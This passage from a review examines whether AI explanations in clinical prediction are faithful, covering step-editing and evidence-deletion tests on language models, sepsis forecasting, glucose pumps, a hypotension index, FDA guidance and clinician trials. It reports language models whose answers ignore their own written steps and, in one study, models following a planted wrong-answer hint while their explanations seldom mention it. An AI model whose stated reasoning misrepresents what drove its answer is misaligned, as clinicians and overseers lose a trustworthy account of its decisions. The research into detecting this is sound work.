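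In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test outside medicine. They chose four tasks in which a fixed rule turns written intermediate steps into an answer, as the SOFA table does. In one, the model marks each item of a grading scheme for a chemistry answer as true or false, and the grade is the weighted sum. They first checked whether the model's answer followed from its own steps. Then they edited a step, asked for the answer again and checked whether the new answer followed from the edited steps.

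Two of their 12 models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama models that the Heidelberg group used, without the medical training.

| Task | Llama 8B: consistent with its own steps | Llama 8B: also after the edit | Llama 70B: consistent with its own steps | Llama 70B: also after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 35% | 27% | 70% | 64% |
| Checking factual claims | 51% | 26% | 81% | 59% |
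| Checking statements against a table | 20% | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Tracing a computer program | 32% | 22% | 60% | 43% |

Across all 12 models, the gap averaged 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks. It tended to be large where a model could get the answer without the steps. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, was consistent with its own steps in 74% of the programming cases but passed both checks in only 16%. It could apparently read code well enough to work out the result from the program and ignore the edited steps.

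Much of the failure came from difficulty with the calculation, which the trained Heidelberg systems have overcome. But one result from Somov and colleagues is direct evidence against using consistency as a substitute for the edit test. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow edited steps. On factual claims, its consistency with its own steps rose from 72% to 93%, while the share of cases in which it passed both checks fell from 31% to 29%. Training can therefore make a model's text much more coherent without making its answer depend on that text.

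A small arithmetic experiment is closer to the Heidelberg training and gives more encouraging results. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on long multiplication with every step written out, and replaced one intermediate number with a random one. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 in 8493 × 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered digit required.

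The edits failed more often in multiplication than in the second task, finding the best path through a grid of numbers. The most common reason was that the model took a shortcut on easy steps. When a step multiplied a number by 1, the model copied the number and ignored the edited digit. The sepsis text also has easy steps. If doctors don't suspect an infection, the label is "no sepsis" whatever the scores are, and when an organ is healthy on both days, its score rarely needs calculating. A model trained on a template could learn to use the written values for difficult cases and skip them for easy ones, so an edit test should report the two groups separately.

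### Removing what a model cites

Most tests on medical language models remove evidence instead of changing it. This makes the result harder to interpret, since nobody knows what the right answer would be without that evidence, and often it would be the same. Suppose a patient's SOFA score rises by 4 because the liver and the kidneys each add 2 points. If a researcher removes the data for either organ, the score still rises by 2, which is enough to keep the sepsis label. A program that applied the rule perfectly would therefore appear to have used neither organ's data.

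That problem affects the striking figures in several recent papers, which mostly use MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the written reasoning of 16 models. On 486 medical questions, deleting a sentence changed the answer less than 2% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini, and 48% for the reasoning version of Grok-4, so results from one model may not hold for another.

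In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models 100 questions, then blacked out the part of the question that each reasoning step relied on. About 10% of the removals changed the answer. The paper also reports that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares a percentage of the initially wrong answers with a percentage of the initially right ones. Each model had initially answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, so a few chance corrections make a large percentage. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points.

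Their other main experiment is more convincing because it tests whether explanations omit something that influenced the answer. The researchers added a hint naming a wrong answer, and the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases.

The review *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (October 2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of medical language models and names the study by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest thing to a solution.

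A larger study of the same kind had appeared in September. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had them name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed in 23.3% of cases. It changed least often when the deleted concept was a symptom (19.2%) and most often when it was an anatomical finding (31.8%).

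The study has no control to test whether deleting something the model did not cite would also change its answer. Some answers change even without a deletion. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the models gave their usual answer in 73% to 96% of the runs, depending on the model. The less stable an answer was, the more "faithful" its explanation appeared. Wrong answers also scored higher for faithfulness than right ones (0.398 against 0.212), which the researchers call a paradox. A simpler explanation is that wrong answers are less stable, so any deletion is more likely to change them. The 23.3% may be too high because of unstable answers, or too low because the questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

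### An erasure test in intensive care

Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, did include a control and used intensive care records instead of exam questions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write the evidence for survival and for death before predicting which will happen. The estimated risk of death comes from the probability the model assigns to the final answer.

For 1,000 patients, the researchers picked sentences at random from the evidence for the predicted outcome. They used another language model, GPT-5.1, to find the measurements those sentences cited. They then erased those measurements from the record and ran the prediction again. As a control, they erased the same number of randomly chosen measurements.

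Erasing measurements at random hardly affected the predictions. As more of the cited measurements were erased, the new predictions agreed less with the original ones, and agreement fell below chance once everything the sentences cited was erased. One would expect this if the citations matter, because the remaining measurements include the evidence for the opposite outcome, so many predictions should reverse.

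The researchers also erased the evidence for half of the sentences and let the model write new explanations. The sentences whose evidence they had erased nearly always disappeared from the new text, while the others mostly remained. In a separate check, only 1.3% of the explanations cited a feature or value that was not in the record.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model's explanation of an intensive care prediction cites measurements that affect the prediction. But erasing random measurements is a weak control, because a very low blood pressure affects almost any prediction of death, and a physician could guess that without seeing the model. A stronger control would be to erase equally abnormal measurements that the explanation did not cite.

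The test also concerns the record, not the written text. The model could compute the risk directly from the blood pressure, without using the sentence that cites it. To rule this out, the researchers would have to edit the sentence and leave the record unchanged.

Jang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that a model's written reasoning can sway its answer. They asked an untrained model, gpt-oss-120b, to reason about 3,228 patients before predicting death or survival. After reasoning, its confidence in its answer was never below 99.98%, even for patients whose outcome was quite uncertain. Without the reasoning, its confidence varied widely. In 72% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict such as "this patient is likely to die", and the answer repeated it.

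The Heidelberg text ends in much the same way. Once the model has written that the total has risen by 4 and that doctors suspect an infection, the label is already determined, so the model's confidence in the word "sepsis" would give almost no information about the patient's risk.

### Closing the direct route

Developers can make an answer depend on the written steps by withholding all other input when the model answers. *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to predict anxiety and depression from phone and wearable data. Its language model first describes a person's behavior in words, then predicts the outcome from that description alone.

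The prediction can't bypass the text in this design, but the text may no longer mean what it says. The researchers had no correct descriptions to train on, so they rewarded the model for descriptions that led to accurate predictions. The same pressure causes leakage in jointly trained concept models. A phrase such as "slightly irregular sleep" could come to signal depression in general, regardless of how the person slept.

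When a label has a published formula, a simpler solution is to have a program apply it. Somov and colleagues let eight of their models pass the written steps to such a program. In most cases, the gap between consistency before and after an edit shrank to less than 3 percentage points. The remaining gap came mainly from errors in copying the steps into the program. In a sepsis system, the language model could write the forecasts and a program could calculate the scores. Physicians could add known exceptions to the program as further rules. The language model would then be needed for scoring only where physicians can recognize an exception but can't say exactly when it applies.

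## Evidence from devices in clinical use

The experiments described so far mostly used stored records, but two technologies that warn when a measurement is about to cross a threshold are already in use. Some insulin pumps forecast glucose and apply a fixed rule to the forecast, so they are small forecast-then-label systems. The Hypotension Prediction Index, which anesthesiologists use during surgery, directly predicts the risk of low blood pressure as a number and displays other measurements to help them decide what to do.

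### Pumps that forecast glucose

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but too much can lower their blood glucose far enough to cause seizures or unconsciousness. The t:slim X2 pump with Basal-IQ, made by Tandem Diabetes Care, receives a reading every five minutes from a sensor under the skin. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in June 2018. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2018) gives the rule for stopping insulin:

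```
suspend if   glucose is forecast to fall below 80 mg/dL within 30 minutes
        or   current glucose is below 70 mg/dL
```

Delivery resumes when glucose begins to rise, or after 120 minutes of suspension within a 150-minute window.

*Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia* describes the forecaster as a simple linear regression. Suppose a patient's glucose has fallen steadily from 126 to 108 mg/dL over the past 15 minutes. A straight line through those readings reaches 72 half an hour later, so the pump suspends insulin. The patient could check the forecast with a ruler, and could also check the rule the pump applies to it. An explanation of this pump can therefore cover both the forecast and the decision to suspend insulin, whereas a list of forecasts from a neural network explains only the decision based on them.

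Other pumps use similar rules. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes the rule in Medtronic's MiniMed 640G, which depends on a low-glucose limit the user sets. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump suspends insulin if glucose is below 130 and is forecast to be about 80 (20 above the limit) or lower in 30 minutes.

In the main Basal-IQ trial, 102 people with type 1 diabetes used the pump for three weeks with the feature on and three weeks with it off, in random order. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for an average of 3.1% of the time with the feature on and 4.5% with it off, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. The medians were closer, at 2.6% and 3.2%. With the feature on, 14 people spent at least 5% of the time below 70 mg/dL, compared with 32 with it off. Average glucose was 159 mg/dL in both periods, so the pump did not prevent low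 readings by raising glucose overall.

The FDA notes that the study was not designed to measure clinical effectiveness. The study also can't show how much the forecast contributed, because switching the feature off removed both conditions for stopping insulin, the one based on the forecast and the simple rule about current glucose. Some of the benefit may have come from the simple rule.

A separate check of the algorithm has the same problem. Tandem ran the algorithm on sensor records from 109 people and compared its decisions with laboratory blood tests. Of 1,809 events, 84% were correct suspensions, meaning that blood glucose was below 80 within the next half hour, 13% were false suspensions, and 3% were missed suspensions. These figures include suspensions triggered by glucose that was already low, so the forecast alone would probably do worse.

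### Why glucose is an easier case

The pump forecasts only glucose, 30 minutes ahead, from readings taken every five minutes, whereas the Heidelberg forecaster predicts 131 variables over a whole day from a table with most values missing. Glucose seldom changes direction abruptly within half an hour, although a straight-line forecast can't account for an upcoming meal.

The pump's rule also tolerates forecast errors better. It compares one number with one threshold, while a sepsis label depends on the worst values of six organ systems, so small errors in several forecasts can change the total. A wrong suspension does little harm because the pump repeats the check every five minutes. In the trial, half of the suspensions lasted ten minutes or less. Low glucose is also dangerous in itself, whereas SOFA points are only signs of the illness that physicians want to find.

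The pump's success therefore shows that applying a threshold to a forecast can work in practice, but it is weak evidence about forecasting sepsis a day ahead. It provides no evidence about explanations, because the pump acts without anyone having to read one.

### How the Hypotension Prediction Index learned

Edwards Lifesciences developed the Hypotension Prediction Index to predict hypotension, defined as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The software analyzes the shape of the pressure wave measured by a catheter in an artery. It produces a number from 0 to 100 every 20 seconds, and an alarm sounds when the number exceeds 85.

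The Hypotension Prediction Index is a logistic regression model. Its developers examined 3,022 features of the arterial pressure wave and more than 2.6 million combinations, then kept 23 (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022, *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated*). Edwards, the manufacturer, has not disclosed which ones.

Their criticism concerns how the developers chose training examples. For examples of approaching hypotension, the developers took moments 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was. For examples without hypotension, they took the middle of 30-minute stretches in which the pressure stayed above 75 throughout. A patient whose pressure held steady at 72 for an hour could never be used as an example without hypotension. In the training data, every pressure below 75 was therefore followed by hypotension, and a model could learn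 this rule without using any other feature of the wave.

Selecting test cases in the same way also makes the index look more accurate than it is. In a test on 52 surgical patients, which the FDA considered when it authorized the index in 2018, 886 of 887 alarms were correct and the AUROC was 0.95. Enevoldsen and Vistisen point to a study by Ranucci and colleagues that avoided this selection and found an AUROC of 0.768, though from only 77 episodes. In an accompanying editorial, Wijeysundera et al. (2022) called for high-quality validation studies without this bias.

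### Comparison with blood pressure alone

Anesthesiologists already watch the mean arterial pressure, so the useful comparison is between the index and an ordinary pressure alarm set somewhat above 65 mmHg. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025) compares the two using recordings from 91 operations in Amsterdam, during which clinicians couldn't see the index. The recordings contained 448 episodes of hypotension. An alarm counted as correct only if it stayed on until the episode began.

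| Alarm | Average warning | Alarms followed by hypotension |
|---|---|---|
| Index at least 85 for 40 seconds | 2.6 minutes | 56% |
| Index at least 85, at once | 2.4 minutes | 31% |
| Pressure below 72, at once | 2.2 minutes | 27% |
| Pressure below 75, at once | 3.5 minutes | 20% |

All four alarms missed 3% of episodes or fewer. The index alarm in the first row ignores brief changes, and its large advantage over the pressure alarms mostly disappeared when Rellum and colleagues made those alarms wait 40 seconds too. They caution that only a trial could show whether the two kinds of alarm are equally useful in practice.

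*Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective*, another observational study, reached a similar conclusion. The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and the current pressure was 0.99. Sorting moments by the index would therefore give almost the same order as sorting them from lowest to highest pressure.

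The Amsterdam group also tested a forecast-then-label method for the same task. It extends the recent change in pressure in a straight line and predicts hypotension if the result is below 65:

```
forecast = 2 × current pressure − earlier pressure
```

If the pressure was 78 five minutes ago and is 72 now, the forecast for five minutes ahead is 66, and no alarm sounds. An ordinary alarm set at 75 would already have sounded. The five-minute version missed about 96% of episodes. Extending a straight line is a crude way to forecast, and a better method might succeed. But the result shows that the pump's success is weak evidence that forecasting will work for other measurements. Bleeding, surgical manipulation or an anesthetic can change blood pressure within minutes, and a forecast that misses the fall is of no use, however easy it is to read.

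### The developers' replies

According to Enevoldsen and Vistisen, the developers argued in their original paper that false alarms at pressures between 65 and 75 were not an important limitation and could even help. Critics replied that these alarms may lead to unnecessary treatment.

Edwards later addressed the method in *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (Davies, Jian and colleagues, 2024). Four of its ten authors worked for the company. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that the original validation excluded a "zone of uncertainty", and they reanalyzed data from nine earlier studies with both the original kind of analysis and one meant to reflect clinical use. That is a reasonable response to the criticism of the tests, but it can't change what the model learned from its training examples.

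A 2019 study that directly compared the index with pressure alone also supports the developers. The index had an AUROC of 0.926 and pressure alone 0.807. BD, the current maker, still cites the study in its *Acumen HPI software bibliography* for the index's "superior predictive ability". Enevoldsen and Vistisen found the result hard to interpret, because the curve for the index had the shape they would expect from biased selection and the curve for pressure did not. The 2019 paper described its methods too briefly to explain the difference.

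### Does the screen explain the number?

When the alarm sounds, the instructions tell clinicians to open a second screen and look for the potential cause. That screen shows blood pressure, pulse, cardiac output (the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute), the resistance of the blood vessels, and several measures of how strongly and evenly the heart is pumping, according to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*.

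These variables can help a clinician choose a treatment. If the amount of blood pumped varies greatly from beat to beat, the patient may need fluid. If cardiac output is good but resistance is low, a drug that narrows the vessels may be better. *Intraoperative hemodynamic management in abdominal aortic surgery* says only that the variables "presumably" help clinicians treat the cause.

But a cause of the patient's low pressure may not be why the index is high. Suppose the index is 92, the pressure is 70 and the screen shows signs of fluid loss. A clinician could easily conclude that the index is high because the patient needs fluid. If the index mostly follows current pressure, it would have been about as high in a patient with the same pressure and plenty of fluid. The signs of fluid loss would then help the clinician understand the patient's condition but explain little about the prediction.

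The close correlation with pressure makes this likely but doesn't prove it. The 23 features come from the same wave as many of the measurements on the screen, so the two sets may partly overlap. An intervention test would settle the question, but researchers would need access to the features to change one while leaving the others alone. The screen doesn't allow this, because the values it displays are not editable inputs. The same is true of the creatinine forecasts displayed beside a kidney risk score, though the screen shows current values rather than forecasts.

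The FDA required a test of whether users might misinterpret the index. It checked whether clinicians understood that they should consider other measurements before acting. Fifteen clinicians worked through a simulated case, and at least 80% met the standard on every item. This is a sensible safety check, but clinicians can pass it without knowing whether those measurements produced the index value.

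### What the trials can attribute to the index

Randomized trials mostly find that patients have less hypotension when clinicians use the index. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries*, a meta-analysis of 11 trials, reports fewer and shorter episodes but no significant difference in kidney injury.

One trial of 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, measured how far blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg, averaged over time. The median was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg with standard care. Patients in the index group also had more high blood pressure and received more phenylephrine, a drug that raises it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come simply from clinicians treating more readily.

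A trial can change other parts of care along with the prediction. One by Habicher and colleagues, described in *Year in Review 2025*, randomized 150 patients having lung surgery. In the index group, a value of 70 triggered a treatment plan that used measurements like those on the second screen to choose between fluid, a heart stimulant and a drug to narrow the vessels. Hypotension fell, but kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without it, which is far too few cases to show a difference in either direction.

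In such trials, the control group gets usual care, while the intervention group gets the prediction, the other measurements, a treatment plan and a reason to watch the pressure closely. The results can't show which of these helped. To isolate the effect of the prediction, researchers could give both groups the same treatment plan, triggered by the index in one group and by a delayed pressure alarm in the other. To isolate the effect of the explanation, they would need to give both groups the same index and plan, and show the second screen to only one.

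A useful warning may have no effect if clinicians don't act on it. An earlier pilot trial by Maheshwari and colleagues found no reduction in hypotension among 214 patients. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the researchers thought that anesthesiologists may have ignored the alerts, or not followed them because the warning was short or the treatment plan was complicated.

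### The US test for decision support software

US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device, and one condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), is not binding but describes how the agency intends to apply the law.

Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyze medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements. It must work with the kind of medical information clinicians normally discuss, and it must support a clinician's judgment without replacing it. The fourth criterion is independent review.

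A forecast-then-label system for sepsis would almost certainly count as a device under the FDA's guidance. The guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician as a device, because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. The FDA reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are more likely to rely on a computer's suggestion and unlikely to have time to review its basis. A clearer explanation would not change the software's status as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the agency still does not define when a decision is time-critical. But the guidance treats predicting heart trouble within 24 hours as a device function, and the Heidelberg model also forecasts 24 hours ahead.

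The input data would be a second obstacle. The Heidelberg forecaster uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings, which the guidance classifies as a pattern when software uses them to detect deterioration.

The recommendations for independent review are still a useful list of what such a system should disclose:

| What the guidance asks for | What a forecast-then-label system could show |
|---|---|
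| How the logic applied to this patient | The forecasts, the organ scores and the published rule |
| Missing or unexpected inputs | "No bilirubin on day 1, scored as 0" |
| The data used to develop the software | For MIMIC-III, one Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012 |
| Results of validation | The share of sepsis cases caught, and the false alarms |

Developers can easily supply the first item with this design, but they would have to add the others. Under the guidance, they should also put the most important information first, which they would not do by listing every forecast.

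It is less clear how much developers would have to disclose about the forecaster. The guidance calls for a plain-language description of the method, which might say that a neural network was trained on data from past patients. But in one of the guidance's examples, software fails partly because clinicians can't see the key variables that influenced its recommendation. A developer could argue that the forecast urine output is the key variable. A regulator could reply that the software computed this forecast from earlier measurements, and that physicians need to review those measurements.

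That question would matter more for slower decisions, where an explanation could affect whether the software is exempt. A program might forecast kidney function over several years from blood tests at separate clinic visits, then apply a published definition of chronic kidney disease. Occasional measurements generally don't count as a pattern, and the physician would have time to check the reasoning. Even then, the guidance calls only for enough information to review the recommendation. Developers may sometimes need to test usability, but the guidance doesn't call for evidence that the explanation improves physicians' decisions.

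## Experiments in which physicians used explanations

We found no experiment in which physicians used a forecast-then-label explanation. Staniek and colleagues did not involve clinicians in evaluating their 2024 forecaster or their 2025 language models.

The closest recent work we found is *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026), which describes a model that tracks a patient's risk of death after a transplant. A specialist with more than 30 years of experience reviewed its risk curves and explanations for 20 patients, including some for whom the model was wrong. The specialist understood them with little guidance and found many of the rises in risk plausible. These are one physician's opinions about a risk score, and the model doesn't forecast the measurements behind that score.

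The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from experiments with other designs. Researchers measured whether clinicians agreed with a model and trusted it, how accurate their decisions were, and how often they followed wrong advice. These outcomes often changed in different directions.

### A sepsis forecast with suggested tests

SepsisLab, an early prototype, resembles a forecast-then-label model in some ways. It draws a curve of the patient's sepsis risk, extends it four hours into the future and shades a range of uncertainty around it. It also suggests laboratory tests that would narrow the range. Zhang, Yu and colleagues designed it after interviewing six clinicians who disliked the sepsis alert in their hospital's software, and they describe it in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023).

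To choose a test, the program simulates possible values for everything that staff haven't measured and records how widely the predicted risk varies. It then fills in one missing test with 500 possible results and calculates the average spread that would remain:

```
expected reduction = current spread − average spread once the result is known
```

Suppose the current spread is 0.20 and would fall to 0.12 with a lactate result or to 0.17 with a white cell count. The program would put lactate first. Clinicians can click on a test to preview its likely effect before ordering it.

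On MIMIC-III records, the underlying model had an AUROC of 0.79 without laboratory results, 0.90 with all of them, and 0.89 with only the 9.6% that the program selected. This comparison is good evidence that the program picks informative tests, but it did not measure the clinicians' own accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the prototype with the same six clinicians, five physicians and a nurse from one hospital. Each spent about half an hour thinking aloud while looking at records from ten patients, half of whom had developed sepsis. All six liked the forecast and the suggested tests, though one warned against showing too much at once. The researchers had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone diagnosed sepsis more accurately with the prototype. The clinicians had also helped to shape the design, so they were likely to judge it favorably.

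One physician said of the tests the model suggested, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". A physician who orders whatever tests a model suggests isn't checking its reasoning.

A forecast-then-label system could suggest tests in the same way, for instance when the label depends on a bilirubin that nobody has measured.

### Agreement with treatment advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied how intensive care clinicians respond to advice they may not like. The 24 participants decided how to treat four real sepsis patients. The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician, which sorts patients into 750 groups by their measurements. For each group, it recommends the doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) that it estimates would give the best chance of survival.

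Each participant treated the first patient without the AI and the second with a written recommendation. For the third, the screen added a chart of the five measurements that had most influenced the model. For the fourth, it instead ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each.

Compared with the written recommendation alone, the chart of measurements made the advice seem more useful, by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and improved its effect on clinicians' confidence by 1.08 points. But clinicians made the same choice as the AI about 42% of the time in all three formats, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen the advice. With 24 decisions per format, that is about ten matches instead of eight.

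Low agreement was not necessarily a bad result, because the researchers deliberately chose moments when the model disagreed with most clinicians, and nobody knows which treatment would have been best. All participants saw the four formats in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected their ratings. For example, they found the cases harder in the last format than without the AI, but this design can't separate the effect of the extra information from that of the session's length.

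Another problem with the chart, which matters for forecast-then-label, was that it explained why the program had put a patient in a particular group but not why that group should receive a particular treatment. Participants understandably read it as a reason for the treatment. One couldn't see why a low result on a kidney test, blood urea nitrogen, would favor fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Another said the chart "makes you try and guess where the recommendations are coming from".

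A physician could make a similar mistake with a list of forecasts by assuming that it explains the forecasts as well as the label.

Twelve of the 24 participants accepted some parts of the advice and rejected others, a pattern Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. For example, they might give the recommended fluid but delay the vasopressor for a few hours. Seven ignored the advice throughout, three either accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two always took at least part of it. Eleven of the 24 wanted to collect information at the bedside, for instance by using ultrasound or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help.

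Forecast-then-label in principle suits negotiation well, because a physician can replace a disputed forecast and rerun the rule, as in the blocked-catheter case. With the AI Clinician, a participant who disputed one measurement could not find out how the recommendation would change.

### Agreement without trust

Agreement and trust changed in opposite directions in an online experiment on strep throat. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, recruited 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely, 48 of them physicians. Each clinician judged four cases with the Modified Centor score, a published rule that adds up points for age and symptoms such as fever, and then four different cases with an AI that had supposedly examined a photograph of the throat.

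The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers wrote by hand. One group saw its accuracy figures beside each answer, another saw how much features such as pus or redness had contributed to the answer, and a third saw similar photographs.

| Support | Agreement with it | Trust (out of 7) | Infections identified | Uninfected patients identified | Uninfected patients referred for a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
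| Centor score | 42% | 4.95 | 10% | 75% | 30% |
| AI with accuracy figures | 69% | 4.65 | 62% | 77% | 45% |
| AI with feature contributions | 63% | 4.62 | 60% | 65% | 51% |
| AI with similar cases | 76% | 4.82 | 62% | 90% | 40% |

Clinicians followed the AI more often than the Centor score but trusted it less, although the difference in trust was not significant for the group that saw similar cases. With the AI, they also sent more uninfected patients for a confirmatory test, which is a reasonable response to advice they did not fully trust. Which tool looks better therefore depends on whether a study measures trust or agreement.

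The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The mock-up was always right, so a clinician who copied every answer would have scored 100%. By contrast, the Centor score put the infected patients' likelihood of infection at only 11% to 17%. A clinician who trusted the score would reasonably have answered "negative", which probably explains why participants identified so few infections with it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the AI gave an explicit diagnosis and the score did not. No group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the experiment can't show what the explanations added.

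The Centor score is still a useful comparison because, like SOFA, it is a published rule that clinicians already know. Clinicians reported understanding it better than the AI presented with accuracy figures or similar cases. Physicians might likewise trust a forecast-then-label display partly because it uses the SOFA table. That trust would be justified for the table, but physicians could easily extend it to the forecasts, which might not deserve it.

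### What an explanation adds to accuracy

To measure the value of an explanation, researchers have to compare an AI's answer with and without one. Four experiments with clinicians did so.

The largest experiment, led by the computer scientist Sarah Jabbour, took place in 2022 and 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes it. Jabbour's team randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see a model's predictions alone or with image-based explanations. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing failure.

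*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with an AI's answer, and then with both the answer and a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the answer.

Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. In the first phase, they saw the images with an AI's diagnosis. In the second, they saw the same images with a diagnosis and an explanation that named the features behind it and marked where they were.

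Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help, and the other three saw output from GPT-4, an older language model. Of these three, one saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, and one saw a list of five possible diagnoses.

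The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Task and explanation | Answer alone, compared with no AI | Answer and explanation, compared with no AI | Added by the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing failure, image-based explanation | +2.9 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| Brain scans, saliency map | +5.2 | +6.0 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Skin lesions, named features | Not compared | Not compared | 2.8 (p = 0.013) |
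| Radiology cases, step-by-step reasoning | +5.0 | +12.2 | 7.2 (p = 0.040) |

The melanoma result is the most relevant to forecast-then-label because both designs explain a label through quantities with medical names. Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or roughly half an image out of 16 for each dermatologist. Of the dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If the explanations had made no difference and the 54 whose accuracy changed had been equally likely to improve or get worse, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

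The dermatologists had also seen every image before they saw the explanations, so some may have improved because they looked twice. No group saw the plain AI twice for comparison. The neurosurgeons worked through their conditions in sequence too and improved very little in the last one, so a further look doesn't always help much. But they were already more accurate and had less room to improve.

The melanoma experiment doesn't show whether the explanation was faithful either. The developers had added an output layer to improve the diagnosis and trained it partly on images without labeled features. Better decisions by dermatologists don't show that the model's diagnosis depended on the features it named, because a reminder to check a mole's border could help a physician even if the model had ignored the border.

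In the radiology trial, the format of the explanation also affected the accuracy of GPT-4's advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain answer and 65% when it listed five diagnoses, counting only the first. One more correct answer in 20 cases could raise physicians' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, so much of the 7.2-point advantage may have come from better answers.

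Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The advantage remained when they adjusted statistically for whether the answer and its explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they instead adjusted for the radiologists' background (p = 0.081). They also looked only at cases in which the model's answers and explanations were right in all formats or wrong in all of them. There, accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain answer, and step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. This analysis is the closest their trial comes to comparing explanations of equally good advice, but the researchers point out that it excludes the cases where the AI's help could have made the most difference.

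### Whether physicians catch wrong advice

An explanation can raise average accuracy just by persuading physicians to follow a model that is usually right, but that persuasion does harm when the model is wrong. Jabbour's team tested this by giving each participant three cases with predictions from a deliberately biased model and three with predictions from the ordinary one.

Participants' accuracy was 73.0% without AI. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with explanations. The difference of about 2 points could have been due to chance, since the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better with explanations. Explanations could therefore have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, but not all of it.

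The radiology trial offers a second test, because the researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. They counted how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model:

| Format | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 63.3% to 80.0% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer, so these figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The evidence is also limited, because only four of the 20 step-by-step answers were wrong, and the radiologists in that group therefore made only about 100 decisions with wrong advice.

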